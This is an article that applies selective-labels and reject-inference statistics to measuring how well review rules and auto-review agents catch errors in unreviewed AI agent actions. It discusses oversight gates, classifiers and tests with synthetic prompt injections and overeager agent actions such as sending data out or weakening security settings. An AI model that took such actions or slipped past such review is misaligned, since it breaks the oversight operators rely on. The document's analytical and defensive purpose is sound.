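# Selective labels and reject inference as precedents for unreviewed AI agent actions

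## Why do lenders, courts and reviewers of AI agents see only some outcomes?

In data with selective labels, an earlier decision determined which cases have a label, meaning a record of whether the case turned out well or badly. A bank has a file on every loan applicant, but it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A court learns whether defendants miss a hearing only if it releases them. Operators of AI agents now face the same gap. They let software run commands and edit files on its own, but people check only some of those actions, and the operators learn about mistakes mostly from those checks.

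Two research traditions have worked on the problem under different names. In credit scoring, the statistical ranking of loan applicants by risk, *reject inference* means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, in order to build or test a scoring model. Hand and Henley reviewed methods for doing this in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) and concluded that the distribution of refused applicants does not help without added assumptions. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the phrase *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which takes bail as its leading example and proposes a method called contraction that uses differences between decision-makers. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated trading, treats the two as the same structural gap. In medicine, *verification bias* is the error in a diagnostic test's measured accuracy when mostly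 those who test positive get the definitive examination; *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes (1983) on it.

### A loan, a bail hearing and a tool call

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company where loan officers decided each application. The company recorded whether borrowers repaid, but only for approved applications, because refused applicants had no loan to repay.

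At a pretrial hearing, a judge can release the defendant outright, release them with conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order detention until trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The judge wants to know whether the defendant, if released, would miss the court date or commit a new crime, and many American courts use a risk assessment tool to score that risk. If the judge orders detention, the court can't observe whether the defendant would have done either.

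An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a shell command, change a file or reach a website. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes the standard safety pattern as an approval gate at which risky actions pause and wait for a person. Such a gate needs a *review rule*, usually a threshold on a risk score, to decide which actions go to a human before they run. These are *flagged actions*. The rest are *auto-approved actions*, which run without human review, and people look at only a few of them later.

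Current products increase the share of agent actions that are approved automatically. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shell commands that ask for wider permissions and network requests that the sandbox blocks ordinarily wait for a person, but a second agent can judge them instead, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this second agent approving low-risk actions without interrupting the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for its coding agent, in which a classifier checks each tool call and the user steps in when the agent asks for approval, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Even when a person reviews an action, the resulting label may be poor. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many click through by reflex. It published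 that figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and it grants that most of the commands are probably harmless.

### Notation and the missing factor

One set of letters covers all three settings.

| | Loan | Bail | Agent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, recorded features | income, repayment history | charge, earlier arrests | the command, the files it touches, its risk score |
| Z, unobservables | the officer's impression of the applicant | what the judge noticed in the courtroom | the reviewer's own knowledge of the project |
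| D = 1, a label exists | the lender approves | the judge releases | a human reviews |
| Y = 1, a bad outcome | default | missed hearing | wrong action |

*Unobservables* are facts that the decision-maker saw and used but that are missing from the data; D'Amour calls them "intangibles". The analyst has the recorded features X for every case, but the outcome Y only where the decision revealed it (D = 1). The same algebra applies whether the labelled cases are the ones that looked safe, as in lending and bail, or the ones that looked risky, as in agent review.

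For a refused applicant, Y is what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden and labels that exist only if the applicant is accepted. A refused loan is an example of the second kind, because no repayment ever takes place. The label for an auto-approved agent action is hidden, because the action ran and was either right or wrong, but nobody recorded which.

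The rate of bad outcomes in the whole population splits into a labelled and an unlabelled part:

P(Y=1) = P(D=1) · P(Y=1 | D=1) + P(D=0) · P(Y=1 | D=0)

We can find the first three factors on the right by counting. The records don't contain the fourth, the rate of bad outcomes among unlabeled cases, because a case without a label has no recorded outcome.

Uncertainty about the overall rate grows with the share of cases that lack a label. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) gives the counts for a German bank that received 9,780 consumer-credit applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. The bank therefore accepted 40.9% of applicants, of whom 4.2% defaulted, and refused the other 59.1%. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as the accepted ones, the rate for all applicants is 4.2%. If a fifth of them would have defaulted, it is 13.5%. The bank's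 records are consistent with any rate from 1.7% (no refused applicant would have defaulted) to 60.8% (all of them would have). The paper also uses the 2014 applications to Lending Club, an American online lender, which received 1,839,397 applications, funded 223,102 and saw 41,161 defaults. It turned down 88% of applications, so the possible rates run from 2.2% to 90.1%. This data set is almost two hundred times as large as the bank's, but the range is wider because a larger share of applications was refused. Additional applications make the estimates of the acceptance rate and the default rate among accepted applicants more precise, but they don't show how often refused applicants would have defaulted.

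### Why the label is missing

To go further, the analyst must make an assumption about why some cases lack labels. Statisticians classify these assumptions by what affects whether a case is labeled, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to lending.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if P(D=1 | X, Y) = P(D=1), meaning that neither the features nor the outcome affects the chance of a label. If a lender approved applicants by lottery, the accepted applicants would be a representative sample of all applicants, and their default rate could be used to estimate the rate among those refused. Kozodoi and colleagues set this case aside for ordinary lending because lenders do not approve applicants at random, although they did have a set of randomly approved loans to test their methods on.

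Labels are *missing at random* if P(D=1 | X, Y) = P(D=1 | X). The name misleads, because the decision may be entirely systematic. The condition says only that among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label exists does not depend on the outcome. A lender that applies its scorecard without exceptions satisfies it: the score depends on X, the decision depends on the score, and nothing else enters. By Bayes' rule the condition implies

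P(Y=1 | X, D=1) = P(Y=1 | X, D=0) = P(Y=1 | X)

so an analyst can learn the default rate for each kind of applicant from the accepted ones and carry it over to refused applicants of the same kind. Averaging over the kinds of applicant the lender refused then fills in the missing factor:

P(Y=1 | D=0) = Σₓ P(Y=1 | X=x, D=1) · P(X=x | D=0)

Labels are *missing not at random* if labelled and unlabelled cases differ in outcome even when their recorded features are the same. In lending, the usual cause is manual overrides. In an example that Kozodoi and colleagues take from earlier work, staff refuse an applicant with a good enough score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment (a British court's order to pay a debt), which the scoring data do not include. Labels can also become missing not at random when privacy rules ban a feature that an old scorecard used, because that feature then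 moves from X to Z.

An example with invented figures shows how a lender's method of selecting applicants affects the overall default rate. A lender sorts 2,000 applicants into two score bands of 1,000. It approves 800 in the upper band, of whom 40 default (5%), and 200 in the lower band, of whom 40 default (20%). The default rate among all approved applicants is therefore 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Suppose the lender chose whom to approve at random within each band. Labels are then missing at random within each band, so the same default rates apply to the refused applicants. We would expect 10 defaults among the 200 refused in the upper band and 160 among the 800 refused in the lower, which makes the rate for all applicants 250 in 2,000, or 12.5%. Now suppose instead that loan officers used information outside the file to choose whom to approve in the lower band, and that 30% of those they refused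 would have defaulted. That makes 240 defaults instead of 160 and raises the overall rate to 16.5%, although the lender's records are identical in both cases.

So we cannot tell from the records which explanation is true, and Kozodoi and colleagues accept that the two conditions are hard to distinguish in practice. Declining the applicants judged most likely to default does not by itself make the missing labels nonignorable (another term for missing not at random), though Bücker calls the labels at the German bank nonignorable "by construction" for that reason. The bank decided with a scorecard built from 13 characteristics. If it relied on those alone, the refused applicants were riskier as a group, but no riskier than accepted applicants with the same 13 values, and the labels are missing at random. They are nonignorable only if something outside the file also influenced the decision.

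### Overlap

The averaging formula has a second requirement, *overlap*, which some authors call positivity. Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label, meaning P(D=1 | X=x) > 0 for every x that occurs. The formula uses P(Y=1 | X=x, D=1) for every kind of applicant x among the refused, and that probability is undefined if the lender never approved anyone of that kind.

A strict cutoff destroys overlap. Suppose the lender in the example had approved everyone in the upper band and no one in the lower. The recorded score would fully determine the decision, so labels would be missing at random by definition. But the records would no longer show the lower band's 20% default rate, and the analyst would have no repayment outcomes for half the applicants. A scorecard applied without exceptions is therefore the clearest example of both labels missing at random and failed overlap.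 Exceptions would bring back some labels below the cutoff, but staff usually make them for reasons outside the file, and then the labels are no longer missing at random. A lender gets both overlap and labels missing at random only if chance, or something else unrelated to repayment, decides some of its cases.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) treat bail, credit and health care in one framework. They prove that the data determine exactly how accuracy trades off against fairness across all possible algorithms if labels are missing at random and there is strict overlap, meaning that every case's chance of being labelled stays above some fixed positive level. With no restriction on how cases came to have labels, the data in general yield only a set of possible trade-offs.

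The law can rule out overlap, meaning some chance of release for every kind of defendant, before any judge sees the case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model trained on released defendants has no such cases to learn from. In the paper's notation, it estimates P(Y | X, D=1), the probability of outcome Y given features X among released defendants, but the user wants P(Y | X), the probability among all defendants. For the kinds of people whom judges always detain, the model can only extrapolate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that this typically requires strong assumptions about how features relate to the outcome, for instance that risk follows the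 same rising curve among people who are always detained as among those who are sometimes released.

Extrapolating from accepted applicants to rejected ones can fail completely. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. A single feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and a ceiling B, and the lender accepts anyone with θx ≥ 0. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a repayment probability of one half. But under any positive θ, the lender accepts only applicants with x = +1 and sees only repayments, so retraining on them raises θ to B. At B = 5, the model gives the other 90% a repayment probability below 1%. Further retraining changes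 nothing, because the lender keeps accepting the same 10%. The example is contrived, since the model has no intercept and cannot predict repayment for both groups at once, but the failure does not depend on unobserved variables or noise.

A fixed threshold for reviewing an agent's actions is a strict cutoff of this kind. Actions below it have no labels unless someone reviews them too.

### Training a model and measuring it

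Missing labels damage both *training*, which means fitting a model that predicts Y from X, and *evaluation*, which means finding out how good a model or rule is on the whole population it will face. The damage to one is a poor guide to the damage to the other.

If the invented lender above chooses applicants by lot within each band, its records give the correct default rates for the two bands, 5% and 20%, so it has no training problem. For the same reason, Kozodoi and colleagues note, a logistic regression needs no correction when labels are missing at random. But approved applicants come mostly from the upper band, so their overall default rate of 8% understates the true rate of 12.5% among all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues warn of a similar problem in testing a scorecard. A test set drawn from accepted applicants contains the cases predicted to be least risky, so it overstates how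 well the scorecard will perform on everyone who applies.

Testing a model only on cases with known outcomes can also hide errors caused by training it only on those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues used records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if the call was investigated. In a partly artificial version of the data, they marked every call with a 90% or lower predicted chance of investigation as "not investigated, no placement". A model trained only on the investigated calls then did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly set aside. Testing on the investigated calls did not reveal this problem, which appeared only in tests on all the calls. In the unaltered data, they found no such difference between the two tests, probably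 because staff had confidently set aside few calls.

Evaluation is also lopsided. When D'Amour compared an automated lending system with the company's loan officers, he could check the cases in which the system was stricter, because an officer had made the loan and the repayment record showed who was right. He could not check the cases in which the system would have lent but the officer had refused, because there was no repayment record. He could therefore tell what the lender would save by being more cautious, but not what it would gain or lose by lending to more people.

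When only flagged actions have labels, an operator can compute the share of flagged actions that proved wrong, but not the *recall of the review rule*, meaning the share of all erroneous actions that the rule flags. Recall equals P(D=1) · P(Y=1 | D=1) divided by P(Y=1), and the decomposition of P(Y=1) includes the unknown error rate among unflagged actions, P(Y=1 | D=0). An operator who computes recall from the labelled actions alone will get 100% for any rule that catches at least one error.

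## How do labels on agent actions differ from those on loans and defendants?

People see a few auto-approved actions as well as the flagged ones, for instance when a user scrolls back through a session or traces a broken build, and those few labels make it possible to estimate the review rule's recall. The example from here on is an invented log of 10,000 agent actions. The review rule flags 1,000 of them, and people review them all and find 200 errors. The other 9,000 run without review, but people happen to look at 100 of those afterward and find 2 errors.

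| | Actions | Looked at by a person | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Auto-approved | 9,000 | 100 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,100 | 202 |

Labels on agent actions differ from a lender's or a court's in four ways. The operator has labels mostly for actions that looked risky, while a lender has them for applicants who looked safe. A refused loan has no outcome, but an auto-approved action ran, so someone can often look up its outcome later. An action that a reviewer blocks has a verdict but no outcome. Finally, the label is usually a reviewer's opinion, which can be wrong, whereas a default or a missed hearing is an event on record.

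Verification bias in medicine is the closer precedent, because it also arises when people mostly check the cases that looked risky. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

### Labels come from the risky end

The invented lender's approved applicants had a default rate of 8%, against 12.5% for the whole population, so they understated the risk. In the agent log, the actions people looked at overstate the error rate instead. People found 202 errors among those 1,100 actions, a rate of 18.4%. If the 100 auto-approved actions they looked at are typical of all 9,000, the whole log contains about 380 errors, a rate of 3.8%. The rate among the actions people looked at is almost five times as high.

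The same log also makes the review rule look better than it is. The rule flagged 200 of the 202 known errors, so its measured recall is 99%. But nearly all the errors it missed are among actions that nobody reviewed, so they aren't counted in the 202. An operator who relied on both raw figures would trust the agent too little and the review rule too much.

### How much agent work runs on automatic approval

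In the invented log, 90% of actions are auto-approved. Developers' own figures suggest the real share can be higher, though they count different things.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's internal use of Codex with an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran without approval inside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit certain files and run local commands. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to decide on only 3 of the 10,000 actions. These ratios depend on the task and on how the user has configured the sandbox. In April 2026, most of the text that Codex's desktop application processed inside OpenAI already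 came from this auto-review mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that outside users of Claude Code with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic also used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls from agents that customers run through its programming interface. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. This is weak evidence of review, since a person can be part of a workflow without judging the particular action. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

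These February figures predate the switch to auto mode, which Anthropic announced in August. By then, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Human labels on single actions have probably become scarcer since.

### Outcomes that exist and outcomes that never will

Unlike a refused loan, an auto-approved command has consequences. For example, it may delete the right file or the wrong one, and tests may pass or fail afterwards. A person who reads the log a week later can often still find out what happened. The missing label is recoverable in principle, although later work overwrites some evidence and some mistakes surface only after months.

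Doctors use long-term follow-up in the same way. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied 1,820 breast tumours at a French cancer centre. Each had a needle test, in which a doctor draws out cells through a thin needle. The definitive check is histology, the examination of tissue, which doctors ordered when the needle test, the imaging or the physical examination gave cause for concern. Of the 771 tumours with a negative needle test, 139 had histology. Doctors tracked another 472 by breast imaging over 18 months and lost contact with the patients in the remaining 160 cases. Follow-up therefore supplied an outcome for three quarters of the tumours without histology.

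The two kinds of outcome are not equally reliable. El Chamieh and colleagues treated histology as perfect and assumed that follow-up was right about 85% of the time, for diseased and healthy patients alike. Statisticians call it *differential verification* when different patients get different reference standards. An operator creates the same problem by judging flagged actions by a reviewer's verdict and auto-approved actions by whether trouble followed. If the 2 errors among the 100 auto-approved actions had been found only through later trouble, and such trouble exposed half of all errors, the true error rate would be 4%, not 2%. The 9,000 auto-approved actions would then contain 360 errors instead of 180.

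Blocked actions raise the same problem as bail decisions, because a reviewer who blocks a command, like a judge who detains a defendant, never learns what would have happened otherwise. Suppose reviewers blocked the 200 flagged actions they judged wrong and let the other 800 run. Later events can reveal that some of the 800 should have been blocked, but not that any of the 200 were harmless. From outcomes alone, the operator can therefore discover that its reviewers are too lenient but not that they are too strict.

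An agent can try something else after a block, which makes it even harder to guess what would have happened without the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where the second agent had denied a request. A good outcome after a denial is not evidence that the denial was necessary, because the original command might have ended well too.

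Researchers can get around the missing outcomes by planting actions whose correct labels they already know. Trębacz and colleagues did this because ordinary traffic inside OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions for measurement. The second agent denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeagerness, such as sending data where the user did not want it or weakening a security setting. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile instructions appear in material that the agent reads. Both figures are recall on manufactured errors, and they apply to real errors only as far as the two resemble each other. On real traffic, the second agent approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This comparison can reveal needless denials, but it includes no requests that users refused, so it cannot show how many of those the second agent would have approved.

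### Correcting for verification bias

In medicine, recall is known as *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients whom a test identifies. The Begg and Greenes correction estimates it from the disease rates among patients who tested positive and among those who tested negative. The choice of which patients to examine may not distort these rates, even when it distorts the totals.

Let F = 1 mean that the review rule flags an action. As before, Y = 1 means that the action is wrong and D = 1 that it has a label. Now that some auto-approved actions also have labels, F and D are no longer the same. By Bayes' rule, recall is

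P(F=1 | Y=1) = P(F=1) · P(Y=1 | F=1) / [P(F=1) · P(Y=1 | F=1) + P(F=0) · P(Y=1 | F=0)]

The log gives the shares of flagged and auto-approved actions exactly. The error rates in the two groups are the difficulty, since the operator sees errors only where D = 1. The correction assumes that

P(Y=1 | F, D=1) = P(Y=1 | F)

or in words, that within each group the labelled actions go wrong as often as the rest. This is the missing-at-random condition with the flag as the only recorded feature. Under it, the operator can put the observed rates into the formula:

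recall = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.038 = 53%

In counts, a 2% error rate among 9,000 auto-approved actions is 180 errors, so the rule flagged 200 of 380 errors in total. Each reviewed auto-approved action counts as 90 actions in the corrected figure, but as only one in the naive figure of 99%.

The correction also lowers the estimated rate of false alarms. The rule flagged 800 of the 898 labelled actions that were correct, which suggests that it stops 89% of good work. After correction, it flags 800 of about 9,620 correct actions, or 8%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example in which correction reverses both conclusions in the same way. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 get an abnormal result, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.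 Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. The biopsied patients alone suggest that the scan detects 91% of cancers and clears 58% of healthy patients. The corrected figures are 57% and 91%, so the scan is a poor detector that rarely raises a false alarm, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

The formula needs labels for at least some of the auto-approved actions. If nobody had reviewed any, the rate P(Y=1 | F=0) would be zero errors divided by zero actions, and recall could not be calculated. This is the same failure of overlap as before. If reviewers had checked 100 of these actions and found no errors, the estimated recall would be 100%, though that estimate would be fragile.

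An outside figure for the overall error rate could fill the gap, and medicine sometimes has one. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, modelled breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers used national statistics to set the cancer rate for all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among those without a mammogram. Operators have no such statistics for agent errors, and an error rate from one agent and one codebase would be a doubtful guide to another.

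### When people look because something seemed wrong

The correction also requires that the outcomes of auto-approved actions not influence which ones people review. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the disease rate within each test group stays unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets the reference examination. If other information about the patient also affects that decision, the rates that the correction multiplies are biased too.

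That situation is more likely in agent review. In Anthropic's February data, experienced users approved more actions automatically than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. When someone steps in after noticing trouble, the action they label is more likely to be wrong than the actions around it.

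In the invented log, the 2% would then be too high for the 8,900 actions that nobody saw. If their error rate were 0.5%, they would contain about 45 errors, and the rule's recall would be 200 out of 247, or 81%. The 2% could also be too low, because people may glance mainly at short, familiar commands that are easy to check and skip long scripts. If the error rate among the unseen actions were 4%, recall would be 36%. The log is the same in every case, so without an assumption about the unseen actions, it supports only a range of values for recall.

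The breast tumour data show how large the distortion can be. Of the tumours with a negative needle test, 139 had histology, which found cancer in 24 (17%). Doctors had sent many of these for histology because the imaging or the physical examination worried them. The correction, when based on the test result alone, assumes the same 17% for the 632 negative tumours without histology, which adds 109 cancers. But follow-up of 472 of those 632 found one cancer. If the 17% had applied, a follow-up that detects 85% of cancers would have found about 69. El Chamieh and colleagues' corrected sensitivity of 86% is therefore almost certainly too low. Pooling histology with follow-up gave 97%.

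The fuller version of Begg and Greenes's method can adjust for the reasons a case was checked if those reasons were recorded. It calculates the disease rate separately for each combination of test result and other recorded features, such as the imaging score, and then averages over all patients. An operator could likewise calculate separate error rates for deletions, network requests and file edits, and weight each by its share of the auto-approved actions. The adjustment fails when something unobservable prompted the review, such as a user's sense that the agent had misunderstood the project.

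*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines how hidden reasons for testing can distort a model as well as the estimate of its accuracy. The researchers trained models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterized patients, three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the same models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 for major cardiac events in the next 30 days, which means the patients they ranked as riskier tended to have fewer events.

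Part of that drop could come from the change of outcome, because untested patients have no record of what a catheter would have found. But models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 for the same events in the same untested patients, so the ECG did contain usable information. The paper's explanation is that doctors give a patient with a normal-looking ECG a catheter only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with disease that the ECG cannot show, and the model learns to treat normal recordings as dangerous.

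In the paper's simulation, hidden disease is unrelated to the ECG in the whole population, but it is accompanied by a clinical sign that prompts testing and that the model never sees. At the settings used, being tested multiplies the odds of hidden disease by six for patients with the most normal ECGs and leaves them unchanged for patients with the most abnormal ones. When hidden disease made up 70% of cases and testing followed the clinical sign closely, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38, which is worse than chance. Reweighting the tested patients by their true chance of being tested, including the effect of the hidden sign, prevented this reversal, but reweighting them by their ECGs did not.

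An operator who retrains a risk score on reviewed actions could run into a similar problem. Harmless-looking commands would enter the training data mainly when a person had spotted trouble, so the retrained score could rank them as riskier than commands that look dangerous. The ECG study makes this plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in agent logs.

### A handful of errors decides the answer

Even with a perfectly random sample, the corrected recall in the example depends on just 2 errors. If people had found one error in the 100, the corrected recall would be 69%, and with three it would be 43%. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which corresponds to a recall between 90% and 24%.

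Cronin and Vickers consider this normal in screening studies, where a good test leaves few missed cases to find. They simulated 5,000 patients with a test whose true AUC was 0.750 and gave about 10% of them the definitive examination, with selection depending only on the test result. In five repetitions with the same patients, the examinations found between zero and four missed cases in the lower half of the test scores, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, close to the true value. But a single study of 5,000 patients was no more precise than one in which 100 patients all had the definitive examination.

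Published results show the same fragility. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a test for the virus behind cervical cancer, with 435 participants, that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. A study of heart scans that found 32 missed cases had a far more stable result. Its sensitivity was 65%, and finding 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have changed that by only three points either way. At an error rate of 2%, an operator would have to review about 1,600 auto-approved actions to find 32 errors. Choosing those actions at random would also remove the suspicion problem.

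### When the reviewer is wrong

All these calculations assume the reviewers' labels are correct. Whether a borrower defaulted is open to dispute only in borderline cases, but whether an agent's action was right is often a matter of judgement, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that people miss many errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could intervene. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right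 figure.

In the second study, participants saw summaries of an agent's completed tasks in three formats. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is only suggestive.

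For the third study, the team built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the original display. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few participants. The reported figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people use the web freely and gave them about five minutes for each answer, which is longer than a person usually spends on a permission prompt.

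Anthropic tested prompts of that kind on 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and testers with no code of their own at stake may care less than developers do. But because the correct answer was known in every session, the test is a cleaner measure of missed errors than any log of real approvals.

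The decline over a session fits reviewer fatigue, which Turan simulates using 125 agent actions that Turan alone labelled as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When that set number is 25, sending the reviewer every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which sends 64% of actions. The finding that more review can be less safe depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a human study, not as a substitute for one.

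Turan also compared labels from three simulated reviewers, language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The reviewers differed over how much risk to accept, though language models may not differ in the way that people do. Their disagreement shows that labeling an action "risky" differs from labeling it "wrong", and an operator who mixes the two kinds of label in one log cannot interpret the resulting error rate.

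The effect of reviewer mistakes on the corrected recall depends on where they occur. Suppose reviewers recognise a share s of the wrong actions and mistakenly condemn a share f of the correct ones. If the true error rate in a group is e, the rate they report is

m = s · e + f · (1 − e), and therefore e = (m − f) / (s − f)

If reviewers never mark a correct action as an error (f = 0) and miss the same share of errors in both groups, s cancels out of the recall formula and the estimate stays at 53%. Marking correct actions as errors does change the estimate, because these mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded errors where real errors are rare. If reviewers catch every error but wrongly mark 1% of correct actions as errors, the true error rate among auto-approved actions is about 1% rather than 2%, and recall rises to 68%. If they wrongly mark 2%, both of the errors found among the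 100 could be correct actions.

Fatigue could make s differ between the groups, since reviewers have 1,000 flagged actions to get through, while those checking a sample of 100 auto-approved actions may take their time. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors in the flagged actions and all of the errors in the sample. The flagged actions then contain 400 errors, of which reviewers found 200, and the auto-approved actions as a whole contain 180. The review rule flags 69% of all errors, which is higher than the corrected estimate, but reviewers stop only 34% of them.

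## How do lenders infer the outcomes of applicants they refused?

A lender cannot follow up a loan it never made, so it has to infer whether a refused applicant would have repaid, whereas an operator can often go back and find out whether an unreviewed agent action was right. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, lists reject inference as the last of five steps in building a scorecard, after grouping the values of each feature, selecting features, fitting the model and measuring its performance.

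In *Can reject inference ever work?*, Hand and Henley sorted the methods by the information they use: a model fitted to accepted applicants, the recorded features of refused applicants, or supplementary information. Most of the methods are easy to try on the invented lender with 2,000 applicants. It approved 800 of 1,000 applicants in its upper score band and 200 of 1,000 in its lower band, and 40 of the approved applicants in each band defaulted. It therefore has to infer outcomes for the 200 applicants it refused in the upper band and the 800 it refused in the lower.

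### Treating every refusal as bad

In the crudest method, the lender marks every refused applicant as a default, adds them to the accepted applicants and fits its model to the combined file. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) note in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that this assumes the default rate among refused applicants is high enough to justify the label. The invented lender would conclude that 1,080 of its 2,000 applicants, or 54%, were bad risks.

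Counting refused applicants as defaulters fails because the new model then mostly predicts the old lender's refusals. If the old scorecard penalised a trait that has no bearing on repayment, applicants refused for that trait enter the new data as defaulters, and the new scorecard penalises it too.

Agent operators are more likely to make the opposite assumption, that an auto-approved action was right if nobody reported a problem. This assumption gives the inflated recall of 99% from the uncorrected log.

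### Extrapolating from accepted applicants

In extrapolation, the analyst fits a model, usually a logistic regression, to the accepted applicants and uses it to predict each refused applicant's probability of default. This assumes that labels are missing at random and that the model holds for kinds of applicants the lender rarely or never accepted. Analysts differ in how they turn the predicted probabilities into labels.

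*Fuzzy augmentation* keeps the probabilities as they are. In MathWorks' *Use Reject Inference Techniques with Credit Scorecards*, a tutorial from the software company, each refused applicant enters the data twice, once as a default with weight p̂ and once as a repayment with weight 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the predicted probability of default. The analyst then fits the model again. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, show that for logistic regression this second fit returns exactly the model the analyst started with. Logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that

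Σ (Yᵢ − p(xᵢ)) · xᵢ = 0

where the sum runs over the accepted applicants and p(xᵢ) is the fitted probability. A refused applicant adds the term (p̂(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ)) · xᵢ to the sum. At the old coefficients p and p̂ are the same, so the added term is zero and the old coefficients still solve the equation. This holds whether or not the labels are missing at random, because the procedure only feeds the model's own predictions back into it.

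*Reclassification* gives each refused applicant whichever label is more probable. Default is rarely more likely than repayment, even among refused applicants, so the method labels nearly all of them good risks. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the resulting model stays biased however large the sample, with predicted probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

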